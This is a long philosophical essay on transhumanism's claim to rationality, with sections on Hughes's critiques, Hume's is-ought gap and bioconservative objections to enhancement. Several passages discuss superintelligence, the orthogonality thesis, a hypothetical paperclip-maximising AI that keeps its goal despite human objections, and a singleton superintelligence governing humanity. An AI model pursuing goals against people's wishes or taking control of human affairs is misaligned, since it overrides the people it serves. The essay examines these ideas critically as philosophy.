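# Transhumanism as a Rationalist Project: The Main Critiques and Their Bearing on AI Enthusiasm

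## What transhumanism claims and why it calls itself rational

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to go far beyond their present physical and mental limits. Its supporters hope to slow or end ageing, raise intelligence, steady the emotions, and eventually become or create posthumans, beings whose capacities far exceed those of any human now alive. The movement took its present form in California in the late 1980s, and many of its members have also written about advanced artificial intelligence. Transhumanists usually present their programme as what people would support if they reasoned consistently. Critics dispute this at nearly every point. Some reject the programme's premises, while others accept them but think they lead to different conclusions.

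Much of the argument concerns human enhancement, which means raising a capacity above its normal level, as opposed to curing a disease. A drug that gives a healthy person a better memory than anyone has ever had is an enhancement, but one that restores a failing memory is medicine.

### Applied reason

The Transhumanist FAQ, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote for the World Transhumanist Association using comments from more than fifty people, ties the movement to reason in its definition. Bostrom (2003) defines transhumanism there as a movement that thinks it possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally "through applied reason", above all by developing technologies against ageing and for greater mental and physical capacities, and by making them widely available. An earlier draft, circulated on a transhumanist mailing list in late 1998 under the title *Defining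 "transhumanism", a new suggestion*, had "applied reason rather than faith". The later version dropped "rather than faith", though the contrast with religion remained implicit.

Bostrom argues that consistency should lead humanists to transhumanism. Humanists already hold that people can improve their circumstances by rational means. The human organism is part of the same natural world, and its present form is probably an early phase of its development, so people can use those means on themselves, going beyond the traditional humanist methods of education and culture. They would not lose what matters by doing so, since on Bostrom's account human value lies in people's ideals, their experiences and the kinds of lives they lead, not in the human shape. Anyone who grants all this but still objects to altering the organism owes an explanation of why improvement should exclude the body. Biology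 can support the claims about the organism but not the claim about where human value lies, and much of the dispute over enhancement depends on that claim.

The philosopher Max More had already put reason among the movement's principles. More was president of the Extropy Institute, the first organisation devoted wholly to transhumanism. "Extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy and stood for intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) lists seven principles, in this order: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, an open society, self-direction and rational thinking. The 1995 version had five and discussed reason under self-transformation. More gave reason its own heading when the list grew to seven, as he told the mailing list in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998).

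Under his principle of "rational thinking", More accepts no final authority, whether a person, an institution, a book or a single principle. All beliefs are fallible and open to test. Feelings and intuitions may carry useful information, but they do not settle anything. "Perpetual progress" means greater intelligence and wisdom, an indefinite lifespan, the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, and endless expansion into the universe. More writes that "the unknown will yield to the ingenious mind". This large prediction is in tension with "rational thinking", because More also places little weight on claims that nobody can check.

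### A short history

Transhumanists like to begin with the Marquis de Condorcet, whose sketch of the progress of the human mind appeared in 1795. More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* quotes a passage in which Condorcet asks whether it would be absurd to suppose that the human species could improve indefinitely. Condorcet thought that death might one day come only from extraordinary accidents or from a slow decay of the vital powers, and that the time between birth and that decay might have no assignable limit. He counted changes to "our natural organization itself" among the possible sources of improvement, along with better instruments and better morals.

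The word reached a wide public much later, through the biologist Julian Huxley's short 1957 essay *Transhumanism*. Huxley, who also supported eugenics, compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of evolution, without being asked and with no right to refuse. He wrote that a scientific exploration of human possibilities would "make our hopes rational" by showing how many of those hopes people could fulfil. His methods were mild by later standards: education, a better social environment and techniques of spiritual development. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, points out that Huxley took a keen interest in technological prediction but kept it out of this essay. Huxley also wanted man to remain man. According to More, the modern movement coined its name independently and came across Huxley's use of it years later.

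The Extropians wanted humans to become something else. More and Tom Bell launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988, and in 1990 More published the essay that gave "transhumanism" its current sense. A mailing list followed in 1991, and a series of conferences began in 1994. Most early members leaned libertarian. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, to attract people with other political views and gain some academic respect for the subject.

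Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started LessWrong in 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement, according to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*. The rationalist community grew around it, a movement that tries to improve reasoning and decisions and that overlaps with transhumanism and AI safety. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, a series of essays, the sociologist James Hughes (2010) counted LessWrong among the central transhumanist blogs. LessWrong's *Transhumanism* entry puts AI first among the technologies of enhancement. Still, rationalists and transhumanists are distinct groups, since a person can practise making better-calibrated forecasts without wanting a radically longer life.

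### Two kinds of rationalist

In the history of philosophy, "rationalist" refers to thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz, who held in the seventeenth century that people can know some concepts or truths independently of experience. On this view, we need reason to know that one and one must make two, because experience shows only that they have so far. Readers who know this older sense sometimes assume that LessWrong's members prefer speculating to looking at evidence.

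*Why I Am Not Rene Descartes*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, answers one such critic, who had declined the name "rationalist" because she was an empiricist. Alexander replies that the two rationalisms share only a name. Yudkowsky's founding statement for the newer one, the *Twelve Virtues of Rationality*, lists empiricism as the sixth virtue and scholarship as the eleventh, and members of the movement bet money on their beliefs to test them against events. Alexander was writing as an insider, and his examples do not prove that rationalists reason better than other people, but they do show that the newer rationalism is not opposed to empiricism.

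LessWrong divides rationality into two parts, using definitions that Hughes quotes from Yudkowsky. Epistemic rationality is the art of bringing beliefs into line with reality, and instrumental rationality is the art of achieving one's values, whatever they are. The second corresponds to what philosophers call instrumental reason, which is reasoning about how to achieve given ends, not about which ends to choose.

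More likewise reports that transhumanists have nearly always thought of themselves as "strong rationalists", while agreeing on little else in the theory of knowledge. He favours pancritical rationalism, a descendant of Karl Popper's philosophy of science. It holds that no belief has a foundation that nobody could doubt, which is what Descartes looked for, and that knowledge grows as people make conjectures and criticise them. More concedes that a small group of transhumanists, admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand, still build on axioms they regard as undeniable. The others don't claim Cartesian certainty, so criticism of it doesn't apply to them, though criticism of their confidence in how far reason can reach still does.

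### Seven commitments

Seven commitments make up most of the transhumanist programme. Each has a counterpart in AI enthusiasm, the belief that advanced AI will greatly improve human prospects and should be built.

- Evidence and argument, and not custom or revelation, should guide what people believe and do. AI enthusiasts extend this trust to machines, and expect a system that reasons better than people to give better advice on how to live as well as on how to build things.
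- Raising human capacities above their normal level makes lives better. Applied to AI, this becomes the assumption that more intelligence in the world is a gain, whatever has it.
- Technological progress is possible and good, and in bolder versions nothing can stop it. The bolder version returns in the argument that somebody will build advanced AI anyway.
- Intelligence can run away with itself. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-feeding rise in machine intelligence that begins when AI can improve AI; the statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Enthusiasts expect it to produce superintelligence, an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and with it the singularity, a break in human history.
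- Minds are patterns of information. This is the ground for uploading, which means copying the structure of a brain into a computer in the hope that the mind continues there, and it also lets people regard conscious machines as humanity's heirs.
- The future could be so vast that it should weigh heavily on choices now. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and longtermists often treat AI both as a way to reach a great future and as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential.
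- The wiser should govern. In its AI form this is the proposal that a superintelligence guide or rule human affairs, at the limit as a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

Few transhumanists hold all seven in their strongest form. More's 1998 principles reject rule by self-proclaimed experts, yet his later essay describes fellow transhumanists who favour some form of world government, possibly controlled by a machine superintelligence. He insists that progress is possible and desirable but not inevitable, and admits that some of his colleagues are drawn to graphs that only go up. On AI, though, the link with the original programme is close. Bostrom's FAQ allows that posthumans might be heavily altered humans, enhanced uploads or wholly synthetic artificial intelligences. Someone who wants posthumans to exist can therefore want AI for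 its own sake, apart from its use as a tool for curing diseases.

### The contradictions Hughes found

Hughes began his essays in January 2010, just as he was stepping down after eight years on the World Transhumanist Association's board. Hughes places transhumanism in the family of Enlightenment philosophies, by which he means the work of those thinkers, from the seventeenth century to the early nineteenth, who wanted people to use critical reason to study nature, devise new forms of government and throw off superstition. He believes that transhumanists inherited the family's quarrels along with its ideals, and he names seven:

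1. Reason undermines itself, and needs a justification from outside reason.
2. Most transhumanists are atheists, but their trust in the power of intelligence breeds theologies of its own.
3. Most are liberal democrats, but a belief in perfectible humans and rational government can lend support to technocratic authoritarianism.
4. They disagree about how much to leave to markets and how much to democratic decision.
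5. They expect unstoppable progress, while knowing that the future is open.
6. Some think that one ethics holds for everybody, and others are relativists.
7. Their materialism casts doubt on the lasting self whose life they hope to extend and enhance.

Hughes drew up this list as a supporter. In a reply to a critic on the website of The New Atlantis, he defended Enlightenment values as the basis of a social order that creates more happiness, wisdom and peace than the alternatives. His list has no separate entry for the intelligence explosion or for claims about a vast future, which is unsurprising, since he was looking for disputes that were three hundred years old.

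Hughes also divides critiques of transhumanism into internal and external ones. An internal critique accepts Enlightenment premises but faults how transhumanists apply them. Some critics call transhumanists "human-racist" for favouring particular kinds of intelligence and feeling when deciding who has moral standing. Hughes classes this charge as internal because it appeals to an impartiality that transhumanists themselves profess. An external critique starts from premises that the Enlightenment does not supply, and he puts the objection that transhumanism threatens the human soul in this group.

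Whether a critique is internal or external does not settle whether it is sound. An external critique may be correct, but a transhumanist who does not share its premise has no reason to accept its conclusion. Bioconservatives, who oppose human enhancement in order to protect human nature or dignity, know this difficulty well. Hughes cites one of them, Yuval Levin, who observed in 2003 that a taboo draws its authority from not being debated, so a conservative who defends one in public has already weakened it. An internal critique puts more pressure on transhumanists, who must answer it, change the programme or give up a premise.

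The line between internal and external critiques is blurred, partly because the Enlightenment never had a single creed. Hughes notes that its thinkers disagreed about faith, the state, knowledge and ethics, and that their ideas were gathered into one core only in hindsight. An appeal to human dignity is external if dignity comes from God, but arguably internal if it comes from Kant's respect for persons. The comparison with religion can also be an internal critique. Hughes writes that Enlightenment thinkers turned the Christian expectation of a Kingdom of Heaven into a belief in inevitable progress. Using only standards of evidence that transhumanists accept, a critic can build on this a debunking argument, which claims that a belief is unreliable because of how people came to hold it.

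### What enthusiasts share with people who fear AI

Critiques of transhumanism often do not help the people who warn against AI, because many of those people came out of the same movement or reason from the same premises. Bostrom already expressed both enthusiasm and concern in his FAQ. He wrote that superintelligence might be the last invention humans ever need to make, and that the main question was how to improve the chances that it would benefit people and not harm them. More describes a later shift towards the study of risks, including, at the extreme, the risk that AI leads to human extinction. He adds that most of the transhumanists who made that shift still support strong but cautious technological advance, because they think that attempts to block it would only increase the danger.

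People who hope that a superintelligence will end ageing and people who fear that it will kill everyone both believe that it can exist and that it would have immense power. Both may also expect it to arrive quickly once machines can improve machines, so a good argument against the intelligence explosion weakens both the hope and the fear. Other critiques weaken only the hope. If a computer cannot carry on a human mind, the hope of uploading fails, but a machine with no inner life could still be dangerous. If greater ability does not make for a better life, enthusiasts lose a reason to build superintelligence, but the reasons to fear it remain.

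## Whether reason can justify its own goals

The first contradiction Hughes found concerns reason. He accepts that reason is a good tool, but he objects that most transhumanists write as though they had also used it to choose their goals, such as longer lives, greater intelligence and continual progress. Hughes thinks they could not have chosen these goals by reason, and his argument has five steps.

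1. Enlightenment thinkers made reason the judge of belief. A custom or a revelation has no authority until somebody gives a good reason for accepting it.
2. Anyone who applies this rule consistently must also apply it to reason, and to the goals that reason serves.
3. Facts alone cannot supply those goals. This is David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought": statements about how things are do not entail a conclusion about how they ought to be, unless one of the premises already contains an "ought". Kant and the utilitarians tried to base ethics on observations about human nature, but they could not explain why it should rest on human nature and not on, say, an ancient religious dogma.
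4. Someone who prefers reason, progress and liberty to tradition and faith therefore starts from a premise that reasoning did not supply. The premise may be as modest as the belief that it is good to achieve one's goals.
5. Transhumanists should defend their first principles as choices, and stop presenting them as results.

Hughes compares the great systems of thought to houses floating in mid-air. He considers the Enlightenment's houses better built than the huts of faith, but equally without foundations. Some have glass floors, through which the occupants can see that nothing supports them. He fears that people who discover this without warning will take fright and turn to faith.

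Hughes supports the fourth step with neuroscience. In 1994 the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients whose brain damage had cut the connection between emotion and decision-making, and Hughes reports that these patients could not make decisions. He concludes that even the wish to stop deliberating and choose comes from temperament. The cases are good evidence that human reasoning needs feeling to reach decisions. They are weaker evidence for the philosophical claim, because they concern what causes a decision, while the argument concerns what justifies one. For example, a person needs oxygen to follow a proof, but this has no bearing on whether the proof is valid.

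Hughes's main example of a transhumanist who avoids the problem is Yudkowsky. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009), Yudkowsky gave LessWrong its two aims of accurate belief and achieving one's values. He added that many of his readers would object to anyone who called one act "rational" and a different act "right", because that person must be using one of the words in an unusual sense. Hughes replies that Yudkowsky raises the question only to settle it by definition. He asks why anyone should want accurate beliefs, where the values come from, and whether the Romantics were correct that valuing instrumental rationality so highly keeps people from beauty, meaning and awe.

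The charge is partly fair, since no definition can show that accuracy is worth having. But Yudkowsky never claimed that reason supplies values. By "your values" he meant anything a person cares about, selfish or not, which is consistent with Hume's view that reason alone cannot determine our ultimate ends. He had also written a long essay on the justification of reason eight months earlier, so he had not refused to discuss it.

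In *The Unsustainable Autonomy of Reason* (2010), a writer for the American religious magazine First Things was "pleasantly shocked" to find Hughes, a transhumanist, telling advocates of Bayesianism to develop better defences of rationality. Bayesianism is the view that beliefs come in degrees of probability, which people should revise by a fixed rule as evidence arrives.

### Whether all starting points are equal

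Even if Hughes is right that every argument for reason starts from some assumption, it doesn't follow that all such assumptions are equally good. He sometimes writes as if it did, as when he says there is "no rational reason why society should reject taboos and superstition" in favour of a transhuman future.

At the start of his essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen on thousands of days. This reasoning assumes that the future will resemble the past. He can defend that assumption with the principle that the simplest theory that fits the facts is probably right. But his only reason for trusting the principle is that it has worked so far, which again assumes that the future will resemble the past.

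Yudkowsky concedes that the Bayesian rules don't break this circle, since what people learn from evidence depends on their prior, the beliefs they held before they saw it. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. One observer began by thinking that the urn-maker had picked the proportion of red balls at random, with every proportion equally likely. Under Laplace's rule of succession, that observer should put the chance of red on the next draw at (3 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 4/11. Another observer began by thinking that the urn held ten red balls and ten white ones. Seven of the remaining eleven would then be red, so this observer should say 7/11. Both have reasoned correctly from the same draws, but they disagree about which colour is more likely to come next. He even allows for minds that always expect the opposite of what has happened before, and that would therefore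 treat their method's past failures as a reason to keep using it.

Yudkowsky replies that people should keep examining their assumptions with the best mind they have, even though that mind already relies on those assumptions. He contrasts this with putting an assumption beyond question. An assumption can fail an honest examination, as in his example of someone who writes on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The claims are consistent with each other, but nobody can explain how writing them down could have given the writer any knowledge of helium. Trust in past experience does better because there is a plausible account of how human brains came to track the world. Natural selection would quickly have eliminated creatures that expected the opposite of what experience suggested. Yudkowsky adds that believers who lose their faith notice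 while still religious that their prayers go unanswered, without first emptying their minds.

This is a good reply as a defence of methods for forming beliefs. We can apply such an examination to a taboo that depends on a false claim about disease, and to a transhumanist forecast. Yudkowsky grants that the reply will not persuade a mind whose own standards tell it to reason backwards, just as he doubts that any argument could persuade a rock.

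The reply works less well for values. Evolution gives people some reason to trust their eyes, because creatures that misjudged cliffs and predators tended to die. But a love of long life or a horror of tampering with nature might have helped people survive whether or not it was correct, so evolution gives no similar reason to think that either feeling is correct.

More responds by giving up the demand for justification. Ojochogwu Abdul observes in *Reflections on James Hughes' Problems of Transhumanism (Part 1)* (2019) that More agrees with Hughes that rationality cannot justify itself, but denies that this is a problem for transhumanists. Under More's pancritical rationalism, no belief has a final justification, so lacking one does not set reason apart. The position is consistent, and it rejects the first of Hughes's five steps. But a person who criticises a value has to appeal to something,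 usually another value, so More's account also leaves the choice of ends dependent on what people already care about.

In practice, two people who share a value can argue from it without having proved it. Hughes's example is Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing. The bioconservative Leon Kass had defended the "wisdom of repugnance", the idea that deep revulsion can be a guide to what is wrong even when people cannot explain it. De Grey turned this argument around in a 2008 essay by asking what could be more repugnant than sickness, ageing and death. According to Hughes, de Grey advised campaigners to start from such feelings rather than from arguments that assume an objective morality. Hughes at first thought this conceded too much, but he later attributed his reluctance to a fear of letting go of his "superior rational ethical viewpoint".

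However, de Grey does not trust every feeling. In the abstract of the same essay, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey in JET*, he blames "psychological forces posing as philosophical arguments" for the belief that ageing differs morally from other causes of death. He compares this belief with older attitudes to slavery, voting rights and homosexuality, whose defenders turned out to be relying on little more than fear of the unknown, faith in a natural order and "similarly unrooted emotions". He therefore needs a way to tell which emotions are well founded.

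In a short piece against Kass, de Grey suggests how such a sorting might go. People find old age dignified or beautiful, he writes, because it tends to come with wisdom. But he argues that this is only a correlation, and that medicine could give the old the health of the young without taking away their wisdom. He also draws on Kass's own Jewish tradition, citing Maimonides, the medieval philosopher and physician, who took the biblical command to put a parapet round a roof as evidence that precautions can prevent deaths. Both arguments start from things Kass already accepts, and neither needs a proof that life is good. However, de Grey identifies no mistake in the view of someone who understands that people could keep their wisdom without physical decay and still values a natural span of life.

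### Mastery and myth

Hughes worries that transhumanists expect reason to supply ends. Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, philosophers of the Frankfurt School of social theory, worried about what happens when people stop asking about ends. They wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* during the Second World War, as refugees from Nazi Germany. By enlightenment they meant the whole advance of thought, which in their view has always aimed to free people from fear by making them masters. But people who want to master things, they argued, learn to see them in terms of their use. In time they see one another, and their own bodies and feelings, the same way. Questions about what the mastery is for come to seem unscientific, so people stop asking them.

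Adorno and Horkheimer called the outcome a return to myth. People in myths must accept the order of things as fate, and people in a society devoted to efficiency come to accept its workings in the same way. In one of the book's images, Odysseus listens to the Sirens while tied to the mast, as his men row on with wax in their ears. He overcomes nature by binding himself and deafening others. By the 1940s, they wrote, "the wholly enlightened earth is radiant with triumphant calamity". They did not want to give up reason, because they thought freedom in society depended on it. They hoped people could reform reason by using it to examine the damage it had done, which makes their critique an internal one in Hughes's sense.

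Alexander Thomas applies the critique to transhumanism in *On Progress and Reason*. Following the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, he separates instrumental reason from ethical reason, which draws on values and lived experience to judge ends, and he accuses transhumanists of using instrumental reason to judge ends too. One of his examples is the philosopher Julian Savulescu's claim that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement because its technology has become too powerful for its moral nature. Thomas objects that this treats morality as an engineering problem. He argues that moral dispositions come from social circumstances, that people disagree about what is good, and that those already in power would probably decide what counted as an upgrade.

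Thomas's darkest examples are Hans Moravec, who expects present-day humans to be "left behind, like the second stage of a rocket", and the writers Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, who describe a regime that would permit many harms for the sake of large benefits to the survivors. In a later book, *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), Thomas adds that the movement's instrumental outlook reflects advanced capitalism. He argues that together they crowd out the inclusivity, plurality and continuous questioning that More and Natasha Vita-More claim for transhumanism.

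Thomas shows that some prominent transhumanists have reasoned in the way Adorno and Horkheimer feared, treating living people as material for a later good, but he doesn't show that wanting enhancement leads to this reasoning. More's principles include self-direction and an open society, and Hughes wants democratic control of the technology. Someone can also want to live to 150 without regarding anyone as expendable. Thomas denies that people can agree universally on what is good, so he needs another standard by which to condemn Moravec. He takes it from Adorno, who thought that people may not know what the absolute good is, but that "what the inhuman is we know very well indeed". Thomas therefore relies on a shared starting point, much as de Grey does.

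A critique of Bostrom's concern with existential risk also draws on Adorno and Horkheimer's interpretation. According to this critique, Bostrom's position rests on his rule of minimising existential risk, a population ethics in the manner of the philosopher Derek Parfit, and an assumption that there are general human values. All three rely on abstractions such as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the critics object that a movement professing concern for all humanity has little to say about the lives people actually lead. They argue that transhumanism itself becomes a myth in attempting to transcend the human condition.

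There is a real danger in reasoning about humanity as a single thing, but the complaint does not refute the three supports, because a universal claim can be true and extinction would kill everyone now alive as well as prevent future lives. Adorno himself came close to Bostrom on one point when he said, in a lecture that Thomas quotes, that progress today means "simply the prevention and avoidance of total catastrophe". But the catastrophe he had in mind was a repetition of Auschwitz, not the loss of a posthuman future.

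### Whose values would guide enhancement

Anyone who sets out to make people morally better must first decide what "better" means, and transhumanists disagree about whether there is one answer for everybody. According to Sven Nyholm's *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner rejects universally valid moral principles and wants everyone to be free to use technology to pursue their own idea of a good life. This may be enough for adults who want to alter themselves, though it seems to make freedom itself a universal principle. It is less helpful for deciding what parents may do to their children, or what posthumans would owe to ordinary humans.

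Hughes thinks that libertarian transhumanists have moved too far towards relativism. In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, he calls for the equality of all persons and for global institutions strong enough to enforce individual rights. Yet he denies that rights are God-given, natural or self-evident, and describes them as social agreements that shift with the balance of political forces. He took a similar position in 2006 in *Saving Human Rights from the Human Racists*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. There he conceded that if rights are whatever people decide, a right to chocolate ice cream for grumpy children could be as basic as the right not to be tortured.

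Charles Rubin, the critic Hughes replied to on the magazine's website, said that Hughes wanted incompatible things, and asked in what sense rights could be universal if they are agreements. Hughes had suggested that humanity's descendants might develop better ethical models. Rubin argued that, on Hughes's account, "better" could only mean better for those descendants, so posthumans might have no obligation to be kind to the humans who came before them. In a second post for The New Atlantis, Rubin argued that Enlightenment thinkers had presented their values as simply true, so anyone who treats those values as products of history has given them up on their own terms. Only a preference remains, which Rubin, borrowing from Nietzsche, called "anti-Enlightenment will to power".

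Part of this objection confuses a rule's scope with its origin. A rule that people made can still be universal in scope. Governments agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, and worded it to cover everyone. Rubin's point about posthumans is stronger. People keep agreements out of self-interest or because they care about one another, and beings much more powerful than humans might have neither motive. Hughes's defence of Enlightenment values by their results would persuade only posthumans who already cared about human happiness.

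### Intelligence and final goals

Hume's gap matters even more for machines, because their designers cannot assume that a machine shares any human feeling. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to instrumental reason. A superintelligence could therefore have the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and keep pursuing it even if it understood exactly why people objected.

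The thesis fits Hume's point well. If facts alone do not entail a goal, a machine will not acquire better goals just by learning more facts. But Bostrom does not need Hume's full theory of motivation, because even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them.

Yudkowsky had made the related claim, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), that for any argument, however convincing it seems to people, some possible mind would reject it. He considers all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A statement about every one of them has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a statement that at least one of them does something has as many chances to be true. He also argues that because a mind is a physical system, an engineer could in principle modify any mind that accepts an argument to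 reject that argument. He concludes that it is a mistake to look for a single moral principle that every AI would have to accept. Hughes had accused Yudkowsky of dismissing the gap between "is" and "ought", but Yudkowsky's warnings about AI depend on that gap.

Engineers do not pick minds at random, so counting possible minds does not show which ones people are likely to build. A system that learns from human writing may pick up human goals along with human knowledge. Its good behaviour would then come from what it learned and how its developers trained it, not from its intelligence as such. Enthusiasts who expect a superintelligence to be good simply because it is intelligent still have to explain where its good goals would come from. Some researchers would deliberately give AI a goal, such as whatever people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, but then somebody has to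 decide whose wishes count.

Moral realists object to this because they believe there are moral facts, which people can discover or get wrong, as they can with facts about chemistry. A mind far better than ours at discovering facts should discover more moral facts too. If anyone who fully grasps that an act is wrong has a reason not to do it, a rational superintelligence would tend to behave better than people do. On this view, a machine that could prove any theorem but never evaluated whether paperclips were worth making would be unintelligent in one important respect.

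Bostrom can grant that there are moral facts. A machine might know them and not be moved by them, just as a person can know that it is wrong to break a promise and break it anyway. Or it might never look into them, if they had no bearing on its goal. The realist may answer that such a machine is not fully rational. That could be correct, but the machine could still be dangerous, because it would only need to be good at planning.

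Another objection does not depend on moral realism. Any goal that would suit human beings is probably too complicated for programmers to write out, so a machine would have to learn it, which would require reasoning about its own goals. It might find no sharp line between its goals and those of other agents, in which case its reasoning could become ethical. A good superintelligence would then be more likely than Bostrom allows, and too much caution would do harm by delaying a machine that might help to end famine or cancer. This argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns which agents are possible, not which are likely. Before relying on the argument, developers would need evidence that their particular system had come to care about other agents' goals and had not merely learned to predict them.

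## Whether more ability makes a better life

Even people who cannot prove that their goals are right share many goals, and nearly everyone values a good memory, a clear mind and a healthy body. Transhumanists extend these values with an enhancement assumption, which holds that if a capacity is good to have, more of it is better, and that current human levels have no special authority. Anyone who accepts both claims has no reason to stop at the normal range, where medicine usually stops.

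In a 2006 essay, Bostrom made the assumption that more ability makes a better life appealing. He asks readers to imagine their 170th birthday, in a passage quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*. They feel stronger than ever, have invented art forms for senses they used to lack, and listen to "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Part of the appeal is that the 170-year-old still enjoys things people already enjoy.

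More is not better for every trait. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord accept that making everybody four inches taller might bring no net benefit, since clothes, vehicles and buildings suit people of the present height. Transhumanists need only the weaker claim that many capacities would be more valuable at a higher level than the present one. Some critics deny even this, and others think enhancement could be wrong even if the claim is true.

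### Four objections

Kass's case for trusting repugnance, which de Grey turned against ageing, comes from a 1997 essay on human cloning. Kass starts from acts such as incest between consenting adults. Most people are sure these are wrong, and surer of that than of any reason they could give. He infers that in such cases revulsion expresses an understanding that arguments cannot fully capture. Many people feel a similar revulsion at manufacturing children, so Kass concludes that the feeling is evidence and that anyone who would override it must supply the reasons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man*, a hostile review of a book by Charles Rubin, reduces this to obeying a clenched gut, though it calls this summary "a bit of a caricature". Kass himself allowed that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. That is a serious concession, because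 a prejudice and a wise revulsion can feel the same. The argument is also weaker for enhancements that repel few people, such as a better memory for names.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel, in *The Case against Perfection* (2004), worries more about parents' attitudes than about harm to the child. He argues that good parents accept children as they come, an attitude he calls "openness to the unbidden", and that parents who select a child's traits are trying to master something they ought to accept, even if the child comes to no harm. He thinks a society used to such mastery would become less humble about talent and less generous to the unlucky, because people would see every weakness as somebody's choice. He concludes that enhancement would be regrettable even if it were safe and available to all. Sandel does not object to medicine, which he thinks restores natural functions and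 so respects what people are given. But this requires a clear line between restoring and improving, and a vaccine is hard to classify because it gives people an immunity they never had. His argument also has less force against adults who want to alter only themselves.

Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School, based his objection on freedom. He held that people can deal with one another as equals only if each can see themselves as the author of their own life. Children can challenge and eventually reject their upbringing, but not a genetic choice their parents made before they were born. Parents who design a child therefore hold an irreversible power over that person. Habermas made an exception for preventing grave diseases, since parents may presume that the child would agree.

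Habermas argued that although no child chooses its genes, it matters whether chance or another person's intention produced them. He has a good point about a child whose parents design it to be a violinist, but it is less clear that a better memory would restrict anyone, since memory is useful for almost any plan of life. Habermas doubted that parents could be sure even a better memory would benefit their child, because a person who cannot forget may suffer for it.

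Rubin questions whether transhumanists know what they mean by "better". His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Transhumanists call their programme an improvement, and an improvement needs a standard that ranks the later state above the earlier one.
2. The standards people have come from human life. Intelligence, pleasure and power may be good in certain human settings, but outside them, as a post on Rubin's work in The New Atlantis puts it, they can become "meaningless, perverse, or destructive".
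3. Transhumanists want to leave those settings behind. Rubin (2009), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, describes their aim as a change so radical that the word "human" might no longer fit the result.
4. They therefore cannot show that posthumans would be better off, and their programme could succeed completely in a world without any humans.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay for The New Atlantis, Rubin says he is struck less by predictions that humanity will end than by how wholeheartedly some people advocate that end. The Claremont Review of Books' *A review of Eclipse of Man*, about his later book, compares enhanced people to birds persuaded to become aeroplanes and asks what would remain of the original birds.

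Bostrom and Ord instead compare enhancement to growing up, which changes children's minds profoundly but which nobody thinks is bad for them. They also imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to acquire modern human intelligence. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry, music or humour, and would have been wrong to conclude that there was nothing to gain. Both comparisons show that a change can be good for reasons that those facing it cannot yet appreciate. But nobody can yet vouch for a posthuman life in the way that adults can vouch for the life children grow into.

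On extinction, First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?* quotes a transhumanist who replies that creating posthumans is dangerous but that not creating them is more so, because technology makes it likely that a humans-only future will end in extinction. This will reassure only those who already believe that posthumans, or machines that succeed us, would preserve what matters about people. The biological species would also end if every human chose to change and nobody died, but that would be very different from everyone being killed.

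Rubin is right that transhumanists have no settled account of the good, as the disagreement between Hughes and Sorgner shows. Doctors and teachers don't have one either, but they can work without one because health and literacy are useful on almost any account. The same is true of modest enhancements, but it becomes less true as the changes grow and the resulting beings have less in common with us.

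### Limits and the inner life

Critics can also try to explain what human limits contribute to a good life. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Rubin suggests that love, courage and charity may be inseparable from the fact that human life is finite. *Humanism and Transhumanism*, in The New Atlantis, makes a related argument, without appealing to faith, about "inwardness", the reflection through which a self develops over time. People acquire it by facing things they cannot change, such as a mortal body with moods of its own, and by meeting those challenges or failing to. If people could order a body the way they order a car, they would have much less to come to terms with.

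The argument is plausible for one of the essay's examples, a life spent in virtual worlds where nothing is at stake, but much less plausible for a longer life or a better memory. Someone who lived to 150 would still face other people's wishes, bereavement and the results of even more past decisions. The essay itself observes that solving one problem tends to create another. Medicine has already removed many hardships, and it would be hard to show that people who survived childhood because of vaccines have shallower inner lives than their ancestors.

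The New Atlantis essay also argues that once enhanced people set the standard, everyone else would have to keep up or lose their prospects and perhaps their standing in society. Libertarian transhumanists promise individual choice, but a person who must take a drug to keep a job has little choice. Athletes already face this pressure with steroids. People can accept this objection without believing that enhancement is bad in itself, and a transhumanist who values self-direction has reason to take it seriously.

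### Raising and lowering memory

Bostrom and Ord suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability, and tended to favour the one they already had. Among customers with a very reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred their own service and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had been getting. In that second group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

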